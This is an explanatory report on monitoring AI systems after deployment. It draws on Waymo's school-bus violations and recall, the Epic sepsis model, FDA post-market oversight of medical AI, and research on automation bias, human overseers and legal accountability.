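These comparisons are rough. The national rate counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo also omits a crash from the serious category when it can't get the police report in time. Serious injuries fell so much that deaths probably fell too, but how much they fell depends on how often a driverless car's serious crashes are fatal. The total mileage also spans many versions of the software, one of which introduced a new fault.

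### How the school-bus problem came to light

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a television station showed video of the incident. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, lists only this incident, which it attributes to a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

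Waymo cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin, where the school district, Austin ISD, has had cameras on its buses' stop arms since 2016. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. The district put the average at 1.5 a week in a letter to Waymo. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

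Waymo was also investigating, and it describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Cars running it would stop for a school bus, wrongly register that they were in its way, and drive on. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing a rise in such events.

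Waymo installed a fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In the filing, Waymo listed 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

These violations caused no collisions, so they don't affect the crash rates described earlier. Waymo's fleet could pass a stopped school bus every day and still report 82% fewer injury crashes, as long as no child was hit. The school bus law is meant to prevent a rare and terrible accident, but a driver breaks it whether or not anyone is hurt. Checking compliance therefore requires a record of what the car did near each bus, which an outside body in Austin had.

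The district's cameras also recorded human drivers, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The citation counts can't confirm this, because Waymo's 19 violations are a tiny share of the total but its cars were also a small share of the traffic. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

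On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and how it monitors whether its cars obey the signals on buses.

### After the fix

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. This is weak evidence against the fix, because the last of the five was on 14 November and Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November. The later incidents are stronger evidence. A car passed a bus on 1 December, and by the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Another followed on 25 March.

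At least one of these incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

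Correcting how the software judges whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. A company that checked only whether the original fault was gone could have declared the repair a success while its cars kept passing buses. There may also have been several causes from the start. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, the earliest from 25 September, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among those 12.

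NHTSA cannot require Waymo to get approval before it releases new driving software, but it can examine whether a recall worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA writes in its summary of the query that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

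A query does not mean that the fix failed. The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the cars had passed ten buses a month in the two months before the fix and four a month in the nine school months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by 60%, yet 36 of the 56 incidents would have come after the fix. Waymo's cars were also driving more miles by then.

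Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Of the Austin incidents described here, 19 came before the fix was complete and at least six came after, so the post-fix majority that NHTSA counted probably includes many incidents that neither the agency nor the schools have made public.

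Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where the district's cameras were still running. But schools close for the summer, some buses have no camera, and the first case that Waymo found in 2025 did not lead to a citation. To find out whether the fix worked, NHTSA would need the number of illegal passes per stopped bus before and after the fix, including those that only Waymo's cars recorded.

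## Medical AI after approval

Waymo runs its own cars and can update the whole fleet in about two weeks, whereas the maker of a medical AI product usually hands it over to hospitals, which use it on their own patients, with their own equipment and routines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised more than 1,600 products that use AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It bases its decisions mostly on evidence from before a product goes on sale, which can't establish how well the product will work in a particular hospital.

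The evidence for approved medical AI devices rarely includes patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Such a search can miss trials, and software that only sorts images may not need a study that measures deaths. Still, for most of these devices, the approval file contains little evidence about whether patients do better.

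A model can also be used in conditions that its training data did not contain. A hospital that treats many transplant patients will see more abnormal blood tests unrelated to infection. A new scanner may produce images with a different contrast. Such conditions also change over time, and the resulting change in performance is a form of drift. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* lists four sources of drift: clinical operations, data acquisition, the patient population and IT infrastructure. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months.

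### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of developing it. Epic supplied the model with its records software and without FDA clearance, so the case illustrates missing local evidence rather than a failed approval. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before any independent evaluation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

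Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert when a score reached 6. The table below is based on their published counts.

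| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients it correctly identified, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, so the alerts could have brought earlier treatment to at most 183 people, or 7% of those with sepsis.

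The Epic sepsis model's AUROC for telling patients with sepsis from those without it was 0.63 (guessing scores 0.5), but Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, which Epic had based on billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors called that definition imprecise but accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a score that rises because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics comes too late to be a warning.

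Results at some other hospitals differ from Michigan's. The AUROC in other outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Clinicians could not easily notice the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time. At Michigan's rates, a doctor who responded to eight alerts would expect one to be real and might well remember it, while the missed cases produced no alert. Only someone who compared thousands of scores with thousands of outcomes could see that the system missed two thirds of cases.

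### What happened to the model afterwards

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, which allowed a direct comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

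The four systems still needed very different alert thresholds to catch 60% of the sepsis cases the researchers analysed at each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

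Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would face more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did better at sites where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients tend to be more complicated.

The last row of the table depends on hospital routine rather than on patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is back, so the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before that point. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. A hospital could raise the lower figure by drawing blood sooner, without changing the software.

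In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Repeated measurement after deployment is less common than a single validation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites one example, a model for diagnosing COVID-19. Over 19 weeks in use, the model's AUROC averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Without the number of patients in each period, a reader can't tell how much of that variation was drift and how much was chance.

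### Outcomes that arrive late, or for only some patients

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which patients had the condition. Hospitals often learn this long after the model made its prediction, and they learn it sooner for patients the model flagged.

Suppose software reads 10,000 screening mammograms and flags 500. Doctors examine the flagged women within weeks and find 60 cancers. Any cancers among the other 9,500 women are found only when a woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screening two years later. Twenty of these women turn out to have a cancer that was visible on the original image.

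| When the hospital checks | Cancers found, flagged women | Cancers found, other women | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two months | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| After two years, tracing half of the unflagged women | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| After two years, tracing all of them | 60 | 20 | 75% |

If a hospital can trace only half of the unflagged women, doubling the ten cancers will give the right answer only if the women it traced are typical. Women who changed hospitals because they were dissatisfied, or who lost their insurance and stopped attending, may have a different rate of missed cancers.

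Even the complete figure describes the software as it was two years earlier. If a new scanner makes the software less accurate today, the outcome data will show the change too late for the women affected. Radiologists could reread a random sample of unflagged images each month, but they would overlook some cancers too. The hospital can also watch for sudden changes in the images or in the share that the software flags. *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes an FDA research programme on detecting such changes. A jump in the flag rate is a reason to investigate, though it might only mean that the hospital has started screening older women. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists auditing with late or sparse outcomes among the open research questions.

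Some patients' true outcomes are never recorded. The 2026 sepsis study counted a case only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it classed patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and the doctors and the model miss the same ten. If the model detects 54 of the other 90, its sensitivity will be 60% according to the records, but the true figure is 54%.

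### Warnings that change what happens

When a useful warning leads a doctor to treat a patient, the treatment may prevent the harm the model predicted, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the data.

In this example, 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. In the left-hand column, nobody sees the alerts. In the right-hand column, doctors act on them and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations.

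| | Alerts hidden | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| All patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |

The predictions are identical in both columns, but the model looks much worse in the second because it helped 30 people. A hospital that judged it by these accuracy figures might switch it off, and the number of deteriorations would go back up to 50. Retraining on the new records could do similar damage, since the model might learn that patients like those 30 are at low risk and stop flagging them.

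Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. The sepsis study's definition required signs of organ failure, a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 alerts include 20 patients with sepsis, and prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organs are failing for a different reason. All 30 now meet the definition, so the share of correct alerts appears to rise from 20% to 30%.

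Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They point out that sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched to the new version, and that the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from the old one. Both facts are reassuring about the switch itself. But the rates could also have stayed steady because wrongly counted cases replaced prevented ones, and the old alerts may have distorted the earlier rates too.

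A randomised trial can measure a model's accuracy separately from its benefit to patients. A hospital could show the alerts on a randomly chosen half of its wards and calculate them silently on the rest. Data from the silent wards would show how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them, and comparing deaths between the two groups would show whether acting on them helps. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model gives weaker evidence, because other things change in the meantime, as *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains. The same review describes preliminary results from a randomised trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system, in which deaths fell by 35.6% and the length of hospital stays by 11.2%.

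Hiding a model's alerts on some wards becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the model. The four health systems in the sepsis study could not test both versions with the alerts hidden, because they were using the alerts to care for patients. Such a trial is easiest to run before the alerts go live.

### How many hospitals check

The American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology in US hospitals has included questions on predictive models since 2023. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers and adjusted them for the kinds of hospital that tend not to reply. About three quarters of hospitals had predictive models in their records software. The table covers only the hospitals that had them.

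| Reported for all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked for bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated or monitored after introduction | not asked | 58.1% |

Some of the remaining 42% of hospitals in the table do check a few of their models. But a chief information officer usually fills in the survey, and a "yes" does not show how thorough the check was or whether anyone acted on the result. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year, and those hospitals may not know whom to call when a model goes wrong.

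Hospitals need money and expertise to check their AI systems. Better-resourced hospitals were more likely both to have predictive models and to evaluate them, according to a University of Minnesota summary of an earlier study of the 2023 answers. In a 2026 survey, 93% of health systems were using AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*).

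There is less evidence about whether clinicians keep a formal role after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears when the software goes live. The review can't show this, because a hospital may have an oversight committee that a research article doesn't mention. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, a true rate of up to 22% of similar studies reporting such a mechanism would be consistent with finding none in 12, at 95% confidence (using the exact version of the rule of three). Clinicians who oversee the software may also rely on it too much or lose their skills.

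### How the FDA connects approval to monitoring

Until the end of 2022, a manufacturer that wanted to change an authorised model substantially had to apply to the FDA again. US law now allows it to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its chest X-ray software on images from new scanners and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of images. Such a plan lets the company respond to drift, but the company still has to detect the drift first.

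Manufacturers must also tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. This system works better for a pump that stops than for a model that fails to raise an alert. When a sepsis model misses a patient, staff see the patient getting sicker but have no particular reason to suspect the software. The reports also omit how often hospitals used the device, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them.

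Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. The United States recorded more than 1,100 medical device recalls in 2025, 145 of them in the highest-risk class, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). These figures cover devices of every kind, so they don't give a recall rate for AI. A separate count for AI would still be a poor measure of accuracy, because a model that misses most of its cases might not be recalled if no one has compared its output with outcomes.

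In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and for practical ways to detect, assess and limit changes in that performance. It took comments until 1 December (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). The American Hospital Association replied on the last day, on behalf of nearly 5,000 members, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of infrastructure and resources. Its members would have to do much of any new monitoring, so they have an interest in limiting it, but the survey results suggest that the shortage is real.

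A year later, the FDA hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to collect some of the evidence by monitoring how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Hospitals that join an advisory group will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will post the results on public dashboards. It will also test some devices in its laboratory. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not appear soon.

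The system could reveal differences between hospitals that none of them could see alone, as the four-site sepsis study did. Its results will depend on which hospitals take part, and volunteers with the staff to supply a year of data probably already monitor their software better than most hospitals do. Twelve months should be long enough to observe sepsis, which develops within hours or days, but not a cancer that appears years after the scan.

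In August, ECRI also extended its network for reporting problems in patient care to cover individual AI errors. Neither project gives ECRI power over a hospital's software. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

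### The UK and the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life, and the AI Act adds further monitoring duties. In June 2025, Great Britain strengthened its rules on monitoring devices after they are sold.

Harvey writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026. He expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it. The hospital surveys support his concern about money, since hospitals that can't afford to collect local data would find it hardest to meet a condition that requires it.

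Draft British guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial in the National Health Service instead of full adoption, Yesil reports. This would tie the evidence to particular products, whereas the American contract sets up a shared source of data and leaves each device's authorisation unchanged. A trial also sets a date by which the health service must review the results and decide. Two years should be enough to count false alarms and see whether the tools save radiologists time. But many prostate cancers grow slowly, and some that the tools miss may not be found until after the trial ends.

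## Human overseers and who is accountable

When a monitor flags something, a person has to decide what to do about it, and someone may later have to answer for any harm. Watching a system, having the power to stop or correct it, and answering for it are separate roles, though companies often describe whoever fills them as "the human in the loop". Suppose a bank uses an assistant built by a software company. A bank employee may read flagged conversations without being able to switch the assistant off. The software company's engineers can change the assistant but may never see a complaint. A customer who lost money would claim against the bank.

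### The Tumbler Ridge records

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a complaint described by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The complaint alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders instead closed the account and failed to act when the shooter opened a second one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it considered alerting the police but did not.

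OpenAI's records could establish what the shooter wrote, when the system flagged it, who read it and what they recommended, but not whether the decision was right. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement from a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, quotes OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Two careful reviewers could read the same messages and disagree about whether the threat was imminent. OpenAI also said that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A lower threshold would catch more real threats but also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

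Whether OpenAI owed the victims a warning is a legal question that even a complete log would not settle. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company asked federal courts on 7 December to dismiss the claims. It argued that it does not have the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

The people who need such a log may also struggle to get it. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A federal judge has since refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

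### Experts who follow wrong advice

The people who watch an AI system can be misled by it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

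| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

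A missing alert can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. If the bank's reviewers know the monitor has cleared an answer, they may also read it less carefully.

Experience sometimes makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have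 missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

### Physicians with language models

Language models produce a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

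A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a much larger benefit. The 58 physicians who completed it were all trained in using language models. Those with access to one averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those limited to conventional resources. The training may have helped, but its effect can't be determined from this trial because both groups received it. The physicians without a model also scored far lower than those in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement. The model alone again scored higher than the physicians who used it, by 11.5 percentage points.

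Neither trial altered the model's suggestions. A later trial by some of the same researchers tested the effect of wrong advice. They gave 44 physicians six cases and, for one group, planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of them. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted the model. The group that received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, although it may have made them less vulnerable than untrained colleagues.

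Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light rating of each suggestion based on three other language models' judgments. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the suggestions alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning about a particular case shows a physician where to look, which a general course cannot do. But the researchers had planted these errors. The three models might miss a natural mistake that they all tend to make, and a green light would then encourage the physician to trust it.

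### When overseers overrule good advice

Overseers can also fail by ignoring a system that is right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide most of the care. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model built into the patient records. The model raised a red alert when it classified an officer's entry as wrong or harmful.

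A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and its verdicts served as the ground truth. The panel rated the advice in 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel considered the officers' choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The officers with the model wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, and after adjustment Agweyu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Anyone who had monitored only the notes would have reported a clear success. Clinicians' opinions would have given the same impression. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool at the same group of clinics, every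 surveyed clinician who had it said it improved their care.

A simple calculation shows when an overseer reduces errors. Suppose the bank uses a tool that approves or rejects loan applications, and a share e of its decisions are wrong. An overseer reverses a share c of the wrong decisions, but also a share f of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the overseer catches half of its errors, the overseer must reverse fewer than about 2.6% of the right decisions. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. As a tool improves, an overseer who overrules it freely is more likely to do harm. If wrongly refusing a loan costs more than wrongly granting one, the bank would have to weight the two kinds of error differently.

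Some combinations of people and AI work well. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, which suggests that the readers were not finding more harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones.

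*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests why screening went better than open-ended diagnosis. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, so checking it takes little effort, while checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but the bank could still apply it by having the loan tool cite the document behind each reason it gives.

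### Whether skills fade

An overseer must also be able to do the task without the system. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

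The comparison covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that other factors might explain the fall. For example, the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have differed from those who had them before.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

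| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results after removal differed significantly from those before. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, although small adenomas accounted for much of AI's benefit in an earlier trial. A doctor who had stopped looking carefully for these small polyps might therefore have scored as well as before.

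Ordinary monitoring would not detect a doctor's loss of skill while the AI is running, because the records contain only what the doctor and AI find together. To detect it, a hospital has to measure some of the doctor's work without the AI, as both studies did.

### Blame without control

Overseers who lack time, information or authority may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that years of automation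 had also left pilots with less practice at the kind of flying the emergency required.

Monitoring records can make this worse, because they usually capture the last human action more precisely than the decisions that led to it. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals left an exact record of the answer. To judge whether blaming the assistant would be fair, an investigator has to ask the company what the camera showed, how long the assistant had to answer and how many other cars were waiting.

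Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Green argues that oversight rules also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

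Defenders of oversight can reply that many of the failed arrangements never gave the overseer a real chance to catch errors. An overseer needs written authority to stop the system, enough time for each case, and training on how that particular system fails. The experiments support part of this reply. Well-designed warnings helped the physicians in Pakistan, and radiologists in Sweden did well on a task that suited them. But training alone was not enough to prevent harm from wrong advice, and the Kenyan officers often ignored good advice that they were free to act on. Each new arrangement therefore still needs the evidence that Green demands.

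The bank could collect such evidence by adding loan decisions it knows are wrong to the overseers' queue. If they catch only one in ten, their approval adds little. The bank could also require written reasons for both accepting and rejecting the system's recommendations, because an overseer who must explain only rejections will find it easier to agree. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. Someone also has to keep checking after launch, and none of the 12 clinical deployments mentioned earlier reported a formal way for clinicians to do so.

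### Who answered in court

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

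Moffatt's screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, but the tribunal still had to decide who was responsible. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had little defence against this finding because it had given the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. Records of testing and corrections might have helped.

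The decision does not bind other courts, but a bank in a similar position should expect to be held responsible for what its assistant tells customers, even if it can later recover the money from the software company.

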